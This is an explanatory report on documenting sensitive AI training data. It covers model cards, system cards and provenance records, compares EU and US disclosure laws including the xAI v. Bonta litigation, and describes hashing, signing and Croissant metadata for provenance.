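# Model cards and provenance records for AI models trained on sensitive data: what to specify and who checks

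## What model cards and provenance records are, and what makes training data sensitive

A model card is a document that a developer publishes with an AI model, describing the model's intended uses, training data, test results and known limits. A provenance record covers only the data. It shows where each part came from, what the developer did to it, and which model was trained on it.

Model cards and provenance records matter more when the training data are sensitive. A model card with little detail does little harm if the model names plants in photographs. Sensitive data covers personal data, data that are unlawful to hold, and hazardous data, from which a model could learn to help cause mass harm. Hazardous data often have peaceful uses as well, such as a paper explaining how a virus enters human cells, which is useful to a vaccine team.

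### How data become part of a model

The models behind today's chatbots are networks of simple processing units, and each connection between units has a numerical strength called a weight. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that developers first collect and clean text, images or audio. They then run billions or trillions of examples through the network while an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce its mistakes. This stage, called pretraining, takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips and produces a base model with broad general knowledge.

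Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as radiological images for a model that will work in hospitals. It needs far less computing power than the initial training, so people outside the original laboratory can do it. Some researchers have fine-tuned highly capable models with as few as 1,000 examples, generated with a stronger model. A derived model is one made from another model by further training, by merging or by learning from its outputs, and it can retain whatever the first model learned.

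Nobody can read a list of training documents from a model's weights. Without a record, outsiders can only test the model and infer what it was trained on. Developers can remove material before training (data filtering), but the finished model contains no record of the removal.

How much harm a gap in the record can do depends on how the model is released. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights and gives users access through a website or programming interface, so it can add safeguards later or withdraw access. Anyone can download an open-weight model and modify it, including by fine-tuning it on any data they choose, and the developer cannot recall the copies.

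The term "benchmark" appears in nearly every model card. It means a fixed set of questions or tasks with a scoring rule, which lets people compare models. If the questions were already in the training data, a high score may reflect memory more than skill, so the reliability of a card's test results depends in part on what its author knows about the data.

### Datasheets and model cards

The first proposals date from 2018 and grew out of concern about unfair models. *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) borrows its idea from electronics, where even the simplest component comes with a sheet listing its operating characteristics and test results. It proposes a similar sheet for every dataset, with questions in seven groups that follow the dataset's life: motivation, composition, collection, preprocessing, uses, distribution and maintenance. If a dataset relates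 to people, its creator must say whether a reader could identify individuals, whether those individuals knew of the collection and consented to it, and whether they can withdraw that consent.

Gebru and colleagues revised their questions after trying a draft on product teams at two large technology companies. The teams tended to avoid the legal and ethical questions, which were grouped in their own section, so Gebru and colleagues spread them through the other sections. After advice from outside lawyers, they also stopped asking whether a dataset complied with regulations and asked for the facts that bear on compliance. A dataset's creator can report how consent was obtained more reliably than they can judge whether it was legally sufficient.

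Model cards followed within months. Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, proposed a record of one or two pages whose first purpose was to show how well a model works for different groups of people. Joy Buolamwini, then a graduate student at MIT, had found that commercial face recognition systems failed to detect her face, and with other researchers she went on to show that such systems made disproportionate errors on darker-skinned women. A single average score hides a failure of that kind. The proposed card has nine sections:

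- model details, such as who built it, when, and which version it is
- intended use, including uses the developer rules out
- factors, meaning the groups, instruments and surroundings across which performance may vary
- metrics, with the reasons for choosing them
- evaluation data
- training data
- quantitative analyses, with results for each group and for combinations of groups
- ethical considerations
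- caveats and recommendations

The paper includes two example model cards. The first covers a model that detects smiles in photographs of celebrities. Its smile detections were wrong much more often for older men than for other groups, which an overall accuracy figure would not have shown. The second covers a classifier that scores how "toxic" an online comment is. Version 1 did badly on text containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian", while version 5 performed much more evenly, so a card for version 1 would have misled anyone using version 5.

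The training data section of model cards was weak from the start. Mitchell and colleagues noted in their template that this information "may not be possible to provide in practice", because the data might be proprietary or under a confidentiality agreement, and they accepted basic details instead. Their own card for a toxicity model uses this exception, describing the data as proprietary and adding a line about comments from forums such as Wikipedia and the *New York Times*. They also acknowledged that a card's accuracy relies on the integrity of whoever creates it, and they doubted that any standard format could soon prevent misleading cards.

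Neither format was a provenance record. Gebru and colleagues stated that they did not intend datasheets for tracking provenance or as proof of what a dataset contains. That requires something closer to an audit trail. *Blueprints of Trust* (Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues, 2025) describes one that records the origin of the data and every later change, with the time, the person and the software responsible. Such a trail can include cryptographic hashes, which are short fingerprints computed from a file. If anyone alters the file, its hash no longer matches. The technical standards for these records were still unfinished when the paper was written.

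### System cards and their present use

A product such as ChatGPT combines a model with an interface, web access and filters that block some requests, and its risks depend on how these parts work together. In February 2022, *System-Level Transparency of Machine Learning*, by Alsallakh, Cheema and colleagues at Meta, proposed a system card to describe the whole system, including how data pass through it. Meta's announcement, *System Cards, a new resource for understanding how AI systems work* (2022), was aimed at everyday users.

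The large laboratories adopted the name for a different kind of document. Promptfoo's *System cards go hard*, a vendor's blog post, tentatively traces the first published card to OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 in 2022. OpenAI published one for GPT-4 in March 2023, and Anthropic later began publishing them too. The cards then grew quickly. Anthropic's card for Claude 3.5, from June 2024, had six pages of assessment, by the count in Workroom Productions' *How do LLM Makers Assess their Models?* (2026), and the card for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 had more than 200.

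Most of the new pages cover the model's dangers and what the developer has done about them. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are one model with two sets of safeguards, Anthropic judges that the model could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon. It also judges, with some uncertainty, that the model cannot replace the rare experts needed to make a novel one. These judgments affect which safeguards the model ships with and who gets access. A developer may also publish a card for a model it decides not to make generally available. Anthropic did so for Mythos Preview, and explained in the card that it made this decision because the model's capabilities had increased so much. Auditors and regulators now read model cards too, because some of the information in them is there to meet legal duties.

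The description of the training data has not grown with the rest of the card. It takes up about half a page of the September card, which runs to more than 200 pages. In it, Anthropic describes a proprietary mix of public web pages, public and private datasets and synthetic data (examples that other models generated), names its web crawler, and mentions deduplication and classification among its filtering methods. When the next version appeared in November, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reviewed its card at length but wrote only one sentence about the training section, saying he found no meaningful differences from earlier ones (Mowshowitz 2026, *Fable and Mythos 5.2*). Developers have a legitimate reason to be brief, because a good data mix is a trade secret. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* acknowledges this, but adds that withholding these details makes the models harder for independent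 researchers and policymakers to study.

### Personal, unlawful and hazardous data

A record of personal data should establish whose data they are. Even without a name, a person may be identifiable. Gebru and colleagues ask whether someone could identify a person from the dataset directly or by combining it with other data, and a job title, a town and a rare illness may be enough. The people concerned have an interest in what happens to their data, so a useful record must let a developer find a person's data if that person objects. This is difficult for text that a crawler collected from millions of pages without anyone asking the writers.

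For unlawful data, the issue is whether anyone may hold it at all. Images of child sexual abuse are the clearest case. Neither consent nor better security would make them lawful to hold, and a developer cannot keep a sample to show an auditor. Pirated books are different because the work itself is lawful and only the copy is unlawful. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a form that EU law requires, lists methods the company may use to screen out illegal content. They include keyword rules, classifiers and hash-matching, which compares files with the fingerprints of known illegal ones. For piracy, the company consulted a US government list of notorious websites.

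Data can be hazardous even if they contain no personal information and are lawful to own. The hazard is what a model could learn from them, which depends as much on the rest of the training data and the model's general ability as on any single document. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites experimental evidence that the choice of data makes a difference. O'Brien and colleagues filtered text related to biological hazards out of a model's pretraining data. Their model was over ten times more resistant to learning the dangerous material through later fine-tuning than models protected by safety techniques applied after pretraining. This is a strong result for open-weight models, where fine-tuning by strangers is the main worry, but a determined person with enough of the right data may still be able to teach the model that material.

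The 2018 formats for model cards and datasheets offer little guidance here. "Model Cards for Model Reporting" does ask about sensitive data, but its example is protected classes of people. The closest question in "Datasheets for Datasets" is whether export controls apply.

One file can belong to all three kinds. Suppose a hospital's records leak, including a file that names a patient and contains the genetic sequence of a dangerous virus found in that patient. Deleting the name protects the patient, but it doesn't make the leaked copy lawful or reduce what a model can learn from the sequence.

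### Who reads the documents

Mitchell and colleagues expected model cards to have many kinds of reader, from software developers to people affected by a model's decisions. When the data are sensitive, three kinds matter most. Users want to know whether the model suits a task and where it fails. People and rights-holders whose material may be in the training data want to know whether it is there and what they can do about it. Safety reviewers want to know what dangerous things the model could have learned and how anyone checked. These reviewers might work for a regulator, an auditor, a platform that hosts models, a funder or a buyer.

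OpenAI's documents for GPT-6 Astra show how much these needs differ. The seven-page public summary is dated 2 September 2026, and OpenAI published the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) the next day. Suppose the owner of a small news site wants to know whether her articles were used to train the model. From the summary, she can learn the name of OpenAI's crawler, the period of collection (roughly March 2013 to May 2026) and how to keep the crawler off her site. She can't learn whether it visited her site, because OpenAI listed types of site, such as "region-specific portals", where the form asks for the most relevant domain names.

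A biosecurity reviewer who opens the same seven pages wants to know whether OpenAI removed any virology before pretraining. She finds only that the text was "filtered for quality and safety". The system card is more useful to her, because in it OpenAI reports at length on attempts to trick the model into giving harmful help and on the model's ability to break into computer systems. The news-site owner gets almost nothing from that document. Its section on data and training has a single sentence describing the data, in which OpenAI says that the datasets were diverse and that its processing reduced personal information.

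Readers also have to find the right document. The *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) describes documentation scattered across white papers, code repositories, cards and blog posts, often with no indication of which version of a model it covers. A hospital may find no document that explains what has changed in a model since last year.

### The trouble with precision

More detail would help the owner of the news site, but it is less clear that more detail is better when the data is hazardous. Gebru and colleagues list as one benefit of a datasheet that researchers without access to a dataset can use the description to reconstruct it. Someone who wants to build a weapon could do the same with material that a developer has filtered out as too dangerous. A list of the excluded papers, with the score a classifier gave each one, would give that person a reading list already sorted by an expert. If the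 model is open-weight, they could also use the list to choose documents for fine-tuning it to restore what the developer took out. Search terms and cut-off scores reveal less, but they would still help someone find the material.

A vague record has the opposite fault of containing too little to check. "Filtered for quality and safety" is true whether a developer removed every paper on dangerous viruses or only spam and a few insults. No test of the model or the data could show the phrase to be false, so a reviewer who relies on it is relying on the developer's good faith. A developer can publish the vague version and show the precise one to a few people it trusts, but someone must then choose those people, and everyone else has to take their word for what they saw.

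## Finding out which disclosures the law requires

Laws in Europe and the United States already require certain documents, so developers are only partly free to choose between a vague record and a precise one. A hypothetical company is about to release a general-purpose chatbot in both places. Its crawler collected forum posts in which named patients describe their illnesses. Its engineers found pirated textbooks in the data and deleted them. Before pretraining, they also removed several thousand virology papers that they thought were too dangerous for a model to learn from. The company wants to know what it must publish about the posts, the textbooks and the papers.

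### The European public summary

The EU's AI Act has special rules for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks and which other companies can build into their products. Article 53(1)(d) requires every provider (whoever puts such a model on the market) to publish a summary of the content used to train the model. The provider must follow the official template in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content*, published on 24 July 2025. The duty covers free and open-source models and every stage of training, from pretraining to fine-tuning. The provider must publish the summary on its own website and wherever it distributes the model, no later than the day the model goes on the EU market.

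In the template's opening section, on general information, the company names itself, the model and its version, and any earlier model that it modified. For text, images, audio and video, it describes the type of content and ticks one of three broad size ranges. The middle range for text runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens (words or parts of words). The company also gives the date of its latest data and the languages covered. These answers describe the data after pre-processing, so they exclude anything the company filtered out.

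The next part, on data sources, is the longest, and the level of detail depends on how the company got the data:

- The company names and links each large public dataset, meaning one that makes up more than 3% of all the public datasets it used for text, say, or for images.
- For data under commercial licence from rights-holders, it states only that it has such licences and which media they cover.
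- It names other private datasets if their existence is publicly known. Otherwise it describes them in general terms, including whether they hold personal data.
- For material crawled from the web, it names its crawlers, explains how they treat paywalls and opt-out signals, and gives the period of collection and the types of site. It also lists the top 10% of domain names by amount of content. Small and medium-sized companies list the top 5% or 1,000 names, whichever is fewer.
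- It states whether it trained on users' conversations with its models, or on data from its other services.
- It names the models that generated any synthetic data, if they are on the market, and describes them if they are not.
- Anything left over, such as books the company scanned itself, gets a short description.

The last part covers processing. The company describes how it respected rights-holders' opt-outs from text and data mining. Under item 3.2, it describes in general terms the measures, such as blacklists, keywords and classifiers, that it took against illegal content. The Commission's examples of such content are child sexual abuse material, terrorist content and the unauthorised use of protected works. The part ends with an optional box.

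The summary will name the patients' forum if enough text came from it, and will otherwise include it under a phrase such as "health forums". A patient cannot learn from either entry whether the company used her own posts. The European Commission decided that listing individual works would go beyond a summary, but it recommends that providers answer rights-holders who ask about a particular domain. For the pirated textbooks, item 3.2 requires only a sentence about the method of removal.

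The virology papers do not belong on the form because they are legal. The nearest category is terrorist content, which under EU law includes instructions for making weapons or hazardous substances for a terrorist purpose, such as an extremist group's bomb-making manual. The definition excludes material circulated for research or education, such as a journal article on how a virus becomes more transmissible.

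The summary's purpose explains much of this. Recital 107 of the Act, which sets out that purpose, explicitly mentions copyright holders. The Commission adds people whose personal data are in the training set, companies that build on the model, and researchers who want to assess the "potential risks and harms associated with the data used". The researchers' aim could have justified a question about hazardous data, but the Commission did not include one.

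If the company trains the model further on new data, it must also update the summary every six months, or sooner if the change is significant. A company that becomes a provider by modifying someone else's model describes only the data it added and names the original model.

### The documents that go to the authorities

Article 53 also requires documents that the public never sees. Paragraph 1(a) requires the company to keep technical documentation ready for national authorities and the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. Annex XI lists the contents, which include the data's type and provenance, the number of data points, how the company obtained and selected the data, curation methods such as cleaning and filtering, and any measures to detect unsuitable sources. Paragraph 1(b) and a separate annex require a shorter version for companies that build the model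 into their own products. The virology filter belongs in both documents as a curation method, although neither annex mentions hazardous content.

Most large developers meet these duties through the *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a voluntary code that independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. Its transparency chapter includes a Model Documentation Form, which shows who is entitled to each item of information. One item covers methods for detecting data sources unsuitable for the model's intended uses. Its examples are illegal content, child sexual abuse material, intimate images shared without consent, and personal data whose processing would be unlawful. A company could reasonably describe its virology filter there too, but the form does not prompt it to.

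The Code's other main document, the Safety and Security Model Report, is more likely to reveal the filter. It applies only to the most advanced models, which the Act classes as posing systemic risk. The Act presumes such risk when training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. In the report, the developer tells the AI Office why it considers the model safe enough to release and describes its risk assessments and safeguards. Every signatory must assess the risk from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, among other risks, and the Code gives filtering of training data as an example of a safeguard. If the company's argument for safety relies on the removal of the virology papers, it has to describe that removal. The public receives at most a summary, and only as far as one is needed to assess or reduce systemic risks.

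A provider that releases a model under a free and open-source licence does not have to prepare the technical documentation unless the model poses systemic risk. It still has to publish the summary, but the summary has no question about hazardous data. The developer of a smaller open-weight model can therefore comply fully without recording whether it removed dangerous biology from its training data, even though the evidence for filtering is strongest for open-weight models.

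The duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and the AI Office began supervising and enforcing them on 2 August 2026. Providers of models already on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to publish a summary. If they can no longer recover some of the information, or could do so only with disproportionate effort, they must state and justify the gaps.

### California's twelve categories

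California's Assembly Bill 2013 took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to generative AI systems released since the start of 2022 that are publicly available to Californians, whether free or paid. Its definitions are broad, according to AGORA's *California AB 2013 (AI Training Data)* (2024), an entry in an online archive of AI laws. "Training" includes testing, validation and fine-tuning, and a "developer" can be a government agency or someone who substantially modifies another developer's system. The law doesn't cover a system that a hospital builds only for its own medical staff, because the definition of "members of the public" excludes them.

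The developer must post documentation on its website with a "high-level summary" of its datasets. The legislature made small amendments in 2025, and the current list is in AGORA's *California AB-1170, SEC. 35 (Generative AI Training Data Documentation 2025)* (2025):

1. the sources or owners of the datasets
2. how the datasets serve the system's purpose
3. the number of data points, which may be a range or an estimate
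4. the types of data points
5. whether any data are under copyright, trademark or patent, or all are in the public domain
6. whether the developer bought or licensed the datasets
7. whether they include personal information
8. whether they include aggregate consumer information
9. whether the developer cleaned, processed or modified the data, and why
10. when the data were collected, and whether collection continues
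11. when the developer first used the datasets
12. whether the developer used synthetic data

The company can answer yes to category 7 for the patients' posts. The pirated textbooks are harder to place because category 5 covers whether works are under copyright, not whether the company obtained its copies lawfully. The virology papers fit category 9, since removing them was a modification with a purpose. Category 9 is therefore the closest any of these laws comes to requiring a public statement about filtering. But the statute does not define how much detail a high-level summary needs, so "We filtered the data for quality and safety" might well be enough. Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, noted in January that the state's attorney general had issued no guidance on the point.

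Early disclosures are brief. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that OpenAI's page groups the data for all its systems into a few broad sources and dates the start of collection to around 2018. OpenAI's European summary for GPT-6 Astra gives March 2013. Readers cannot tell whether the two dates refer to the same thing.

The law has three narrow exemptions. The first covers systems whose sole purpose is "security and integrity", a term from California's privacy law that includes detecting security incidents, resisting fraud and protecting people's physical safety. A general chatbot that also helps security teams does not qualify. The second covers systems whose sole purpose is to operate aircraft in the national airspace. The third covers systems that the developer built for national security, military or defence purposes and makes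 available only to a federal entity. A chatbot that a company sells to both the public and the Pentagon does not qualify, and neither does a biodefence model that a university releases to researchers everywhere, because both are available to others besides a federal entity.

The law does not exempt dangerous data or expressly allow redaction. If a developer worries that listing its sources would help someone make a weapon, its only option is to describe them in general terms.

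### Reports on frontier models

California deals with catastrophic risks in a separate law, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025). It covers developers of "frontier models", which are general models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. These developers must publish a transparency report before or at a model's release. The report must give the developer's website, a way to contact it, the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses and any restrictions on use. A large developer, with annual revenue above $500 million, must also summarize its catastrophic-risk assessments and their results, and describe how far outside evaluators took part and what else it did to follow its own published safety framework. A developer can comply by including all this in a model card or system card.

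The report has no item on training data. The law's definition of catastrophic risk includes expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon that could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. So if our company is large enough, it must summarise its assessment of whether the chatbot could give such help. It has to mention the virology filter only if its safety framework requires filtering.

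The law's rules on redaction are more useful for hazardous data than its list of contents. A developer may redact what it must to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe the character of each redaction and the reason for it, as far as that reason allows, and keep the full text for five years. A developer could publish a statement that it removed virology papers, withhold the search terms it used to find them, and tell readers that it has withheld them. The law also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how the developer manages it, except for reasonable statements made in good faith. That ban would probably apply to a statement about filtering even if the developer had published it voluntarily.

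New York and Illinois have largely copied this approach. New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires the same transparency report with the same redaction rules, but the safety framework must describe the developer's practices "in detail". The governor signed the final amendments in March 2026, and they take effect on 1 January 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (Senate Bill 315), which the governor signed in July 2026, also requires developers to publish a redacted report of an annual independent audit, with a summary of the findings. Neither state's transparency report has an item on training data.

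### The challenge in xAI v. Bonta

On 29 December 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI sued California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, to stop the state from enforcing AB 2013, which was due to take effect three days later. The next day xAI posted a short disclosure for its chatbot, Grok, and said the disclosure revealed no trade secrets.

The trade-secret argument rests on the Fifth Amendment, which bars the government from taking private property without compensation, and American courts can treat a trade secret as property. *xAI v. Bonta* (Simpson, 2026) quotes the complaint, in which xAI argued that its datasets "are valuable precisely because they are not public". The company later told the appeals court that even a partial account of its sources could show rivals what to collect. Sokhansanj thinks the argument has some force for older models, since the law reaches back to 2022 and their developers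 had more reason to expect secrecy. But OpenAI and Anthropic had already posted general disclosures. If California accepts those, xAI would have to explain why the same level of detail would expose secrets only in its case.

The free-speech argument matters more for other laws. When a state orders a company to publish something, it compels speech, and the First Amendment limits its power to do so. The limit is stricter for some kinds of speech than for others. xAI wants strict scrutiny, which would require California to show that the law serves a compelling interest and is closely fitted to that interest. California treats the summaries as factual product information, for which courts require much less justification.

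Judge Jesus Bernal refused xAI a preliminary injunction on 4 March 2026. PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026) reports that the trade-secret claim failed at this stage because xAI had written about the industry in general, without alleging that its own datasets were unique or its cleaning methods distinctive.

Bernal held that the law probably concerns commercial speech, because it helps people choose between competing models. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) extracts his reasoning. He applied an intermediate test, which requires a substantial public interest and a rule that directly advances it without going further than necessary. He thought it "strains credulity" that no consumer could learn anything useful about a model from its data, and gave the example of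 someone who wants to know whether a model was trained on certain medical data. He also rejected the argument that the law is too vague, because xAI had used the word "dataset" throughout its own complaint without apparent difficulty, and because a list of topics can be clear enough without being complete.

In a cautious ruling, Bernal found a "distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win on free speech, and he allowed that evidence might show high-level summaries are of little use to consumers. Accepting more general summaries would weaken xAI's trade-secret claim, but it would also make it harder for California to argue that the summaries inform consumers.

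xAI appealed, and the Ninth Circuit heard the case on 18 November 2026. One of the judges, Danielle Forrest, asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends. The court had not ruled by 28 November, according to Popular AI. The disclosure duty remains in force in the meantime, and the district court has paused its own proceedings. Even a win for xAI would bring only temporary relief at first, since the appeal concerns the injunction and not the final outcome. A broad ruling on free speech could still do wide damage. As Sokhansanj points out, xAI's reasoning would call SB 53 and the RAISE Act into question as well. Those laws are less exposed to the trade-secret argument because they allow redaction.

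### Whether any law requires a public account of hazardous data

None of these five laws requires a developer to disclose publicly whether it removed dangerous biology from its training data or trained on it. The European summary and AB 2013 require public information about data, but not about whether the data is hazardous. SB 53, RAISE and SB 315 address weapons and mass harm without requiring information about data.

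The company's European summary would reveal some hazardous data by accident. If the company had kept the virology papers and they came from a large public dataset, it would have to name that dataset in the summary, and a specialist might recognise it. The summary would reveal less about data the company removed, because the template describes what remains after filtering.

Specialised biological models are another gap. As a rule of thumb, the Commission's guidelines treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. A model trained on viral genomes to design new proteins would probably not fit that description. It would also fall outside the frontier laws, which cover only models with broad training data and general output. AB 2013 might apply, because its definition of generative AI covers synthetic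 content that resembles the training data and lists text and images only as examples. No court has decided whether a genetic sequence counts. If it does, this consumer law would require the developer to disclose the data's sources and general type, which is more than any law on catastrophic risk would require about that model's training data.

In the xAI appeal, supporters of AB 2013 have presented it as a safety measure. *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026), from the advocacy group Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), argues that removing certain training data is probably the best safeguard against the misuse of AI for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and that without transparency about the data, "we cannot tell if this has been done". The second point is right, but Category 9 of AB 2013 would reveal only that a developer had modified its data and for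 what purpose, which is far too little for anyone to confirm that a particular kind of material is gone.

The table sets out what each law requires.

| Rule | Document | Public or confidential | Personal data | Unlawful data | Hazardous data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 53(1)(d) | Public summary of training content | Public | Use of user data; general nature of some datasets | General description of measures to remove illegal content | No item, unless the material is also illegal |
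| EU AI Act, Article 53(1)(a), with the Code's documentation form | Technical documentation | Confidential; authorities can request it | Methods to detect data whose processing would be unlawful | Methods to detect illegal content | No specific item; filtering counts as curation |
| EU AI Act rules on systemic risk, with the Code's safety chapter | Safety and Security Model Report | Confidential; summary published where necessary | No specific item | No specific item | Weapons risks, and filtering if it serves as a safeguard |
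| California AB 2013 | Training data documentation | Public | Whether the data include any | Whether works are under copyright, but not whether copies are lawful | No specific item; whether and why the developer modified the data |
| California SB 53 | Transparency report | Public, with redactions | None | None | Summary of catastrophic-risk assessments; no data item |
| New York RAISE Act (from 2027) | Transparency report | Public, with redactions | None | None | As in SB 53 |
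| Illinois SB 315 | Transparency report; audit report and summary | Public, with redactions | None | None | As in SB 53; the audit covers compliance with the Act |

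## Writing the provenance record, from first source to derived model

The documents these laws require all draw on the same facts about the data. If our hypothetical company gathers those facts only when it has to fill in a form, its engineers will have to reconstruct year-old decisions, some made by people who have since left. Keeping a provenance record during the work is easier. The company can keep most of the record private and take from it what it needs for each form, regulator or buyer.

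### The fields of the record

No single standard requires all the fields below. The example entries describe the forum posts in which patients discuss their illnesses.

| Field | Example entry | What a reviewer can do with it later |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Name of the forum and the address of every page collected | Find one person's posts, or everything from a site that turns out to be unlawful |
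| Date and method of collection | Company's own crawler, version 4.1, 3–9 March 2026 | Compare the crawl with the forum's terms and opt-out signals on those days |
| Licence or legal basis | No licence; the ground in data protection law that the company relies on, with its written assessment | See the company's legal claim and dispute it |
| Processing steps | Name-removal tool, version 2.3; duplicate removal; 41,000 pages before, 36,500 after | Rerun a step, or find every file that a faulty tool processed |
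| File fingerprints | A hash of each file before and after each step | Confirm that a file is the one in the record |
| Training stage and share of tokens | Pretraining; 0.0003% of tokens; each page used once | Judge how much the data could have affected the model |
| Models | Versions 1.0 and 1.1 of the base model | Work out which models a problem in the data affects |
| Access | Four named engineers, and one contractor in April | Investigate a leak, or check that only approved people handled the data |

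How useful a provenance record is depends on its level of detail. If a patient wants her posts removed, the company can find them from a list of page addresses, but not from an entry that reads "web crawl, 2026". A crawl can cover billions of pages, so the crawler has to log the addresses automatically.

The share of tokens is easy to misreport. In guidelines on the AI Act, the European Commission (2025) describes an unnamed model trained 164 times over on 61 billion tokens, or about 10 trillion tokens in total. Either number could be recorded as the size of the data. The developer should give both, because models memorise repeated passages more readily, which matters if the passages are about patients. A small share can also have a large effect, since a thousand well-chosen examples can be enough for fine-tuning.

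The record also needs entries for material the company took out, such as the pirated textbooks and the virology papers. These entries could follow the "drops manifest" that *Rollout Cards* (Masters, Liu and Albrecht, 2026) proposes for tests of AI agents. The manifest lists what an analysis left out and why, and shows whether the published remainder is complete, redacted, open only to approved readers, or reduced to a description. None of the 50 popular training and testing code repositories examined in the paper reported failed or skipped runs beside the headline score. A training-data record with no entries for removals has the same fault, because a reader can't distinguish data the company removed from data it never had.

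### Fingerprints and signatures

The fingerprints in the table are cryptographic hashes. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, produces 256 bits for a file of any size, usually written as 64 characters. Nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same SHA-256 hash, so a reviewer who receives a file two years later can recompute its hash and compare it with the record. A match shows that the file has not changed, but it can't show that the company trained on that file or described it correctly.

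Hashes are useful for data that the company is not allowed to keep. It can delete the pirated textbooks, retain their hashes and recognise the same files if a later crawl picks them up. This works only for exact copies, because a new scan of the book or a file saved in another format will have a different hash.

Publishing hashes can also reveal sensitive information. Anyone can reverse the hash of a phone number by hashing every possible number and looking for a match. If the company published a hash for each virology paper it removed, someone could download public papers in bulk, hash them and recover much of the list. A single hash of the whole list is safer. Outsiders can't practically use it to identify individual papers, but a reviewer who is later shown the list can check that the company hasn't altered it since publishing the hash.

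To add a digital signature, the company signs the record's hash with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can then check who signed the record and whether it has changed since. Sidhpurwala and colleagues describe using hashes or signatures at several points along the data's route, which would help a reviewer find the step where a file changed. A signed record can still be false, but signing makes it harder for the company to deny having issued it. Signing is not yet routine for model cards. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) lists cryptographic signing among its proposals for future work.

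### Licences and the Data Provenance Initiative

Dataset licences have often been poorly recorded. The Data Provenance Initiative, a group of legal and machine-learning researchers, audited 44 collections of fine-tuning data containing more than 1,800 text datasets. The researchers traced each dataset to its creators, looked for the licence the creators had chosen, and compared it with the licence listed on popular hosting sites. *A large-scale audit of dataset licensing and attribution in AI* (Longpre, Mahari et al., 2024) reports that the sites omitted licences at rates above 70% and had error rates above 50%.

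Those figures come from work that began in 2023 and cover only text for fine-tuning, so they don't indicate today's error rate. But they show why a developer should check the licence on a hosting page before copying it. Many people handle a dataset, and anyone who repackages it can drop or change its licence terms.

A dataset's licence can be correct yet omit restrictions on the source content. The Initiative's later paper, *Bridging the Data Provenance Gap Across Text, Speech, and Video* (2024), examined nearly 4,000 datasets. Fewer than a third had restrictive licences, but more than 80% of the source content in widely used datasets carried non-commercial restrictions. A provenance record therefore needs the terms of the original sources as well as those of the dataset.

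Terms also change over time. *Consent in Crisis* (2024) examined 14,000 web domains and found that restrictions on crawlers rose sharply within a year. By 2024, about 5% of all tokens in C4, a widely used web dataset, came from sites that fully restricted crawling. Among the dataset's most actively maintained and important sources, the figure was 28%. Without a collection date, nobody can tell whether a crawler ignored a site's refusal or visited before the site refused.

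### Free text and Croissant

Most developers describe their data in prose in a model card. Prose works well for reasons and doubts, because the company can explain why it thought the forum was public or admit that its name-removal tool struggles with nicknames. But Jain, Akhtar and colleagues (2024), in *A Standardized Machine-readable Dataset Documentation Format for Responsible AI*, point out that natural-language documentation lacks a standard structure and is hard for software to process. If a court orders the withdrawal of a dataset, nobody can reliably search thousands of prose cards for every model trained on it, because the cards may describe the dataset differently or not name it at all.

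Croissant is a machine-readable format for describing datasets. The industry consortium MLCommons maintains it, and version 1.1 dates from January 2026. The *Croissant Format Specification* (MLCommons, 2026) requires every description to include a name, a licence, a creator, a publication date and a list of files. Hashes are optional but strongly recommended for datasets with fixed versions. For a file that is still changing, such as today's share prices, the specification advises against a hash until the file is final. A developer who trains on changing data should therefore save a copy and hash that.

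Croissant records provenance with PROV-O, a vocabulary from the web standards body W3C that links entities such as files, activities such as a crawl, and agents, which can be people or software. The company could record that a certain file came from a crawl that ended on 9 March, and that version 2.3 of its tool then produced a second file from it. These links can describe a whole dataset, one file, one column or a single value. At the finest level, the record can itself become sensitive. One of the specification's examples attaches the annotator's age and gender to every label on an image.

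Croissant can also express conditions of use. It borrows codes from medical research, such as "General Research Use", and a rights language that can limit a dataset to non-commercial work or to research on Alzheimer's disease. An AI agent can check automatically whether these conditions allow it to use a dataset, but a metadata file can't stop someone from downloading the data and ignoring them. In its announcement of the new version, MLCommons (2026) calls the format "an active enforcer of data governance", which is true only for agents built to check the conditions and obey them.

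Machine-readable conditions can be wrong too. In the specification's example of a restricted health dataset, the explanation describes a permission for general research, but the code beneath it permits health, medical or biomedical use. A program would apply the code without detecting the mismatch, which a person reading both would notice.

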